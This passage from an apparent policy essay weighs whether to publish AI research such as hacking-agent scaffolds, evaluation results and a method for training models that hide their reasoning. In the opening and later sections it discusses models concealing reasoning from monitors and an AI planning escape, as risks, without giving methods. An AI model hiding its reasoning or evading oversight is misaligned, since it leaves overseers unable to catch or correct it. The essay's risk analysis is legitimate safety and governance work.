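Publishing a method for training models that hide some of their reasoning would most benefit people who can train large models, and it would hurt people who supervise agents. One reason to publish is that safety researchers need such models to learn how to monitor them, but they could do much of this work on an already trained model, without a general method for making more. The team could give vetted researchers access to the model and publish how much reasoning it hides and how often monitors miss its misbehaviour.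 Publishing these results would also warn regulators that the method works.

Of the four cases, this one gives the clearest reason to withhold the design, unless nearly every major developer already uses the method. Outsiders would then need the details to judge the developers' safety claims.

### Between publishing and silence

Each of these compromises has a weakness that a team should plan for.

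One option is to release the evaluation but not the agent, roughly as ARC Evals did in 2023. This offers little protection when the agent is simple, as Broadley's was. Broadley spent two or three hours on the prompt, and ARC Evals had already described the basic loop. Withholding the agent also makes it harder to check whether an evaluator's poor result is due to the model or a bad scaffold.

An aggregate result, such as ARC Evals' count of how many agents completed each task, can hide differences that matter for safety. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced scientific results with the same accuracy, 82.1%, under two different scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. If one of those 12 tasks had involved a dangerous ability, a government that saw only the average would not have known which agent had it.

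A delay like Z.ai's two weeks with GLM-5.3 is useful only if people have work to do before the release and enough time to finish it. A leak or accidental disclosure may also end the delay early. The Claude Code leak of March 2026 was the second in just over a year, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports that days earlier, Anthropic had accidentally made close to 3,000 files public, including a draft announcement of its Mythos model. A team that plans a delay should prepare its warnings and countermeasures at the start, in case it loses control of the release date.

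*Access for vetted researchers.* Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in this way. Whoever keeps the list of approved users may exclude people with a good reason to be on it, and might not have sole control over it. Happe and colleagues note that the US government opposed Anthropic's plan to let more companies use Mythos. Such decisions could especially affect researchers outside the United States.

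A trusted intermediary, such as an outside evaluator, can examine confidential material and publish a conclusion. METR did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and published a range of 75 to 350 minutes for the model's time horizon. But OpenAI had to approve the report, so readers had to trust both organisations. An independent researcher with a new scaffold may not find an intermediary, since evaluators are already busy with the large companies.

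A team can combine these methods. For the hacking scaffold, it might publish the success rates immediately, give the code to vetted defenders, and set a date for deciding whether to release the rest. Setting a date for the training method would be a mistake, because time alone does not make hidden reasoning easier to monitor.

### What people with different threat models can agree on

People who fear AI takeover, criminals, or one company gaining too much power can all support publishing the evaluation report, because they all need governments and outsiders to know what existing agents can do. They differ only over details, such as how fully to describe a failure.

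They can also mostly agree about the training method. Hidden reasoning makes it harder to notice an AI system that is planning to escape, and it could make it harder to catch a criminal customer or find a secret loyalty that a developer has trained into a model. Supporters of mutual disclosure would want the method disclosed under rules that bind every developer, but without such rules they have much less reason to want one team to publish it alone.

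People will find it harder to agree about the hacking scaffold. Christiano wrote in 2023 that if agents posed large new risks of their own, he would be even keener for people to explore them sooner, while models were weaker. Someone who worries mainly about this year's victims would see the same discovery as a reason to slow down. Both might accept that publication would cause a few more attacks and give governments an earlier warning, but still disagree about which matters more.

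People who fear a sudden acceleration in AI progress and people who fear concentrated power disagree most about agents that automate AI research. The first group wants to keep the design of such an agent from everyone, including the leading companies. But if one of those companies has already invented it, the second group wants its rivals and the public to have it too. Better estimates of how soon others would find the design would narrow this disagreement, since a secret that lasts two weeks gives nobody much power and prevents little acceleration. If the secret would last a year, the disagreement may remain because the two groups want different things.

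### Authors as judges of their own work

A serious objection to deciding case by case is that authors usually answer the questions themselves, and they want to publish. They can tell a conference that their scaffold is a major advance and tell a safety reviewer that anyone would have found it within a month. They may believe both claims, but if the scaffold was that easy to find, it is a smaller advance than they think.

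The literature on hacking agents gives some support to this worry. In Happe and Cito's review, all 54 papers named someone who would benefit from the work, but only 17 listed attackers among the people affected by it. Only four explicitly weighed the harms against the benefits and stated a decision. Authors may have thought about harm without writing it down. The sample is also biased, because a team that weighed the harms and decided against publishing would not appear in it.

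Happe and colleagues found that authors often defend their work by describing their prototypes as too weak for real attacks. That may stop being true when a better model comes out, so Happe and Cito want each paper to explain how future models would change its assessment of the risks.

A fixed rule would leave less room for such reasoning. An organisation could publish scores by default, withhold methods that hide an agent's reasoning, and require outside review for everything in between. Authors would still influence how their work was classified, but would find it harder to present a new training method as a minor addition to an evaluation. The rule would sometimes be wrong about unusual results, so reviewers would need the power to make exceptions.

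The reviewers should include someone who builds agents, since that person can best judge how soon others would find an improvement, and someone who would use the results to protect people. Neither should get credit for the paper. The reviewers should write down their estimates before discussing them, so that one confident author is less able to sway everyone, and then act on the average. Averaging also reduces the unilateralist's curse. A safety organisation may also need such reviewers because its staff can be too cautious when critics would blame them for a harmful release but would never hear about a useful one they withheld.

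Teams could also start to measure how long others take to reach the same result, which is the input that matters most for an ordinary scaffold. Before each decision, they could record their estimate and store a time-stamped description of the result. If they withhold it, they can watch for the first similar publication. If they usually expect a month and others usually take six, they have been publishing too readily. Twenty such predictions would show a team how far to trust its next estimate, though they would not settle the debate.
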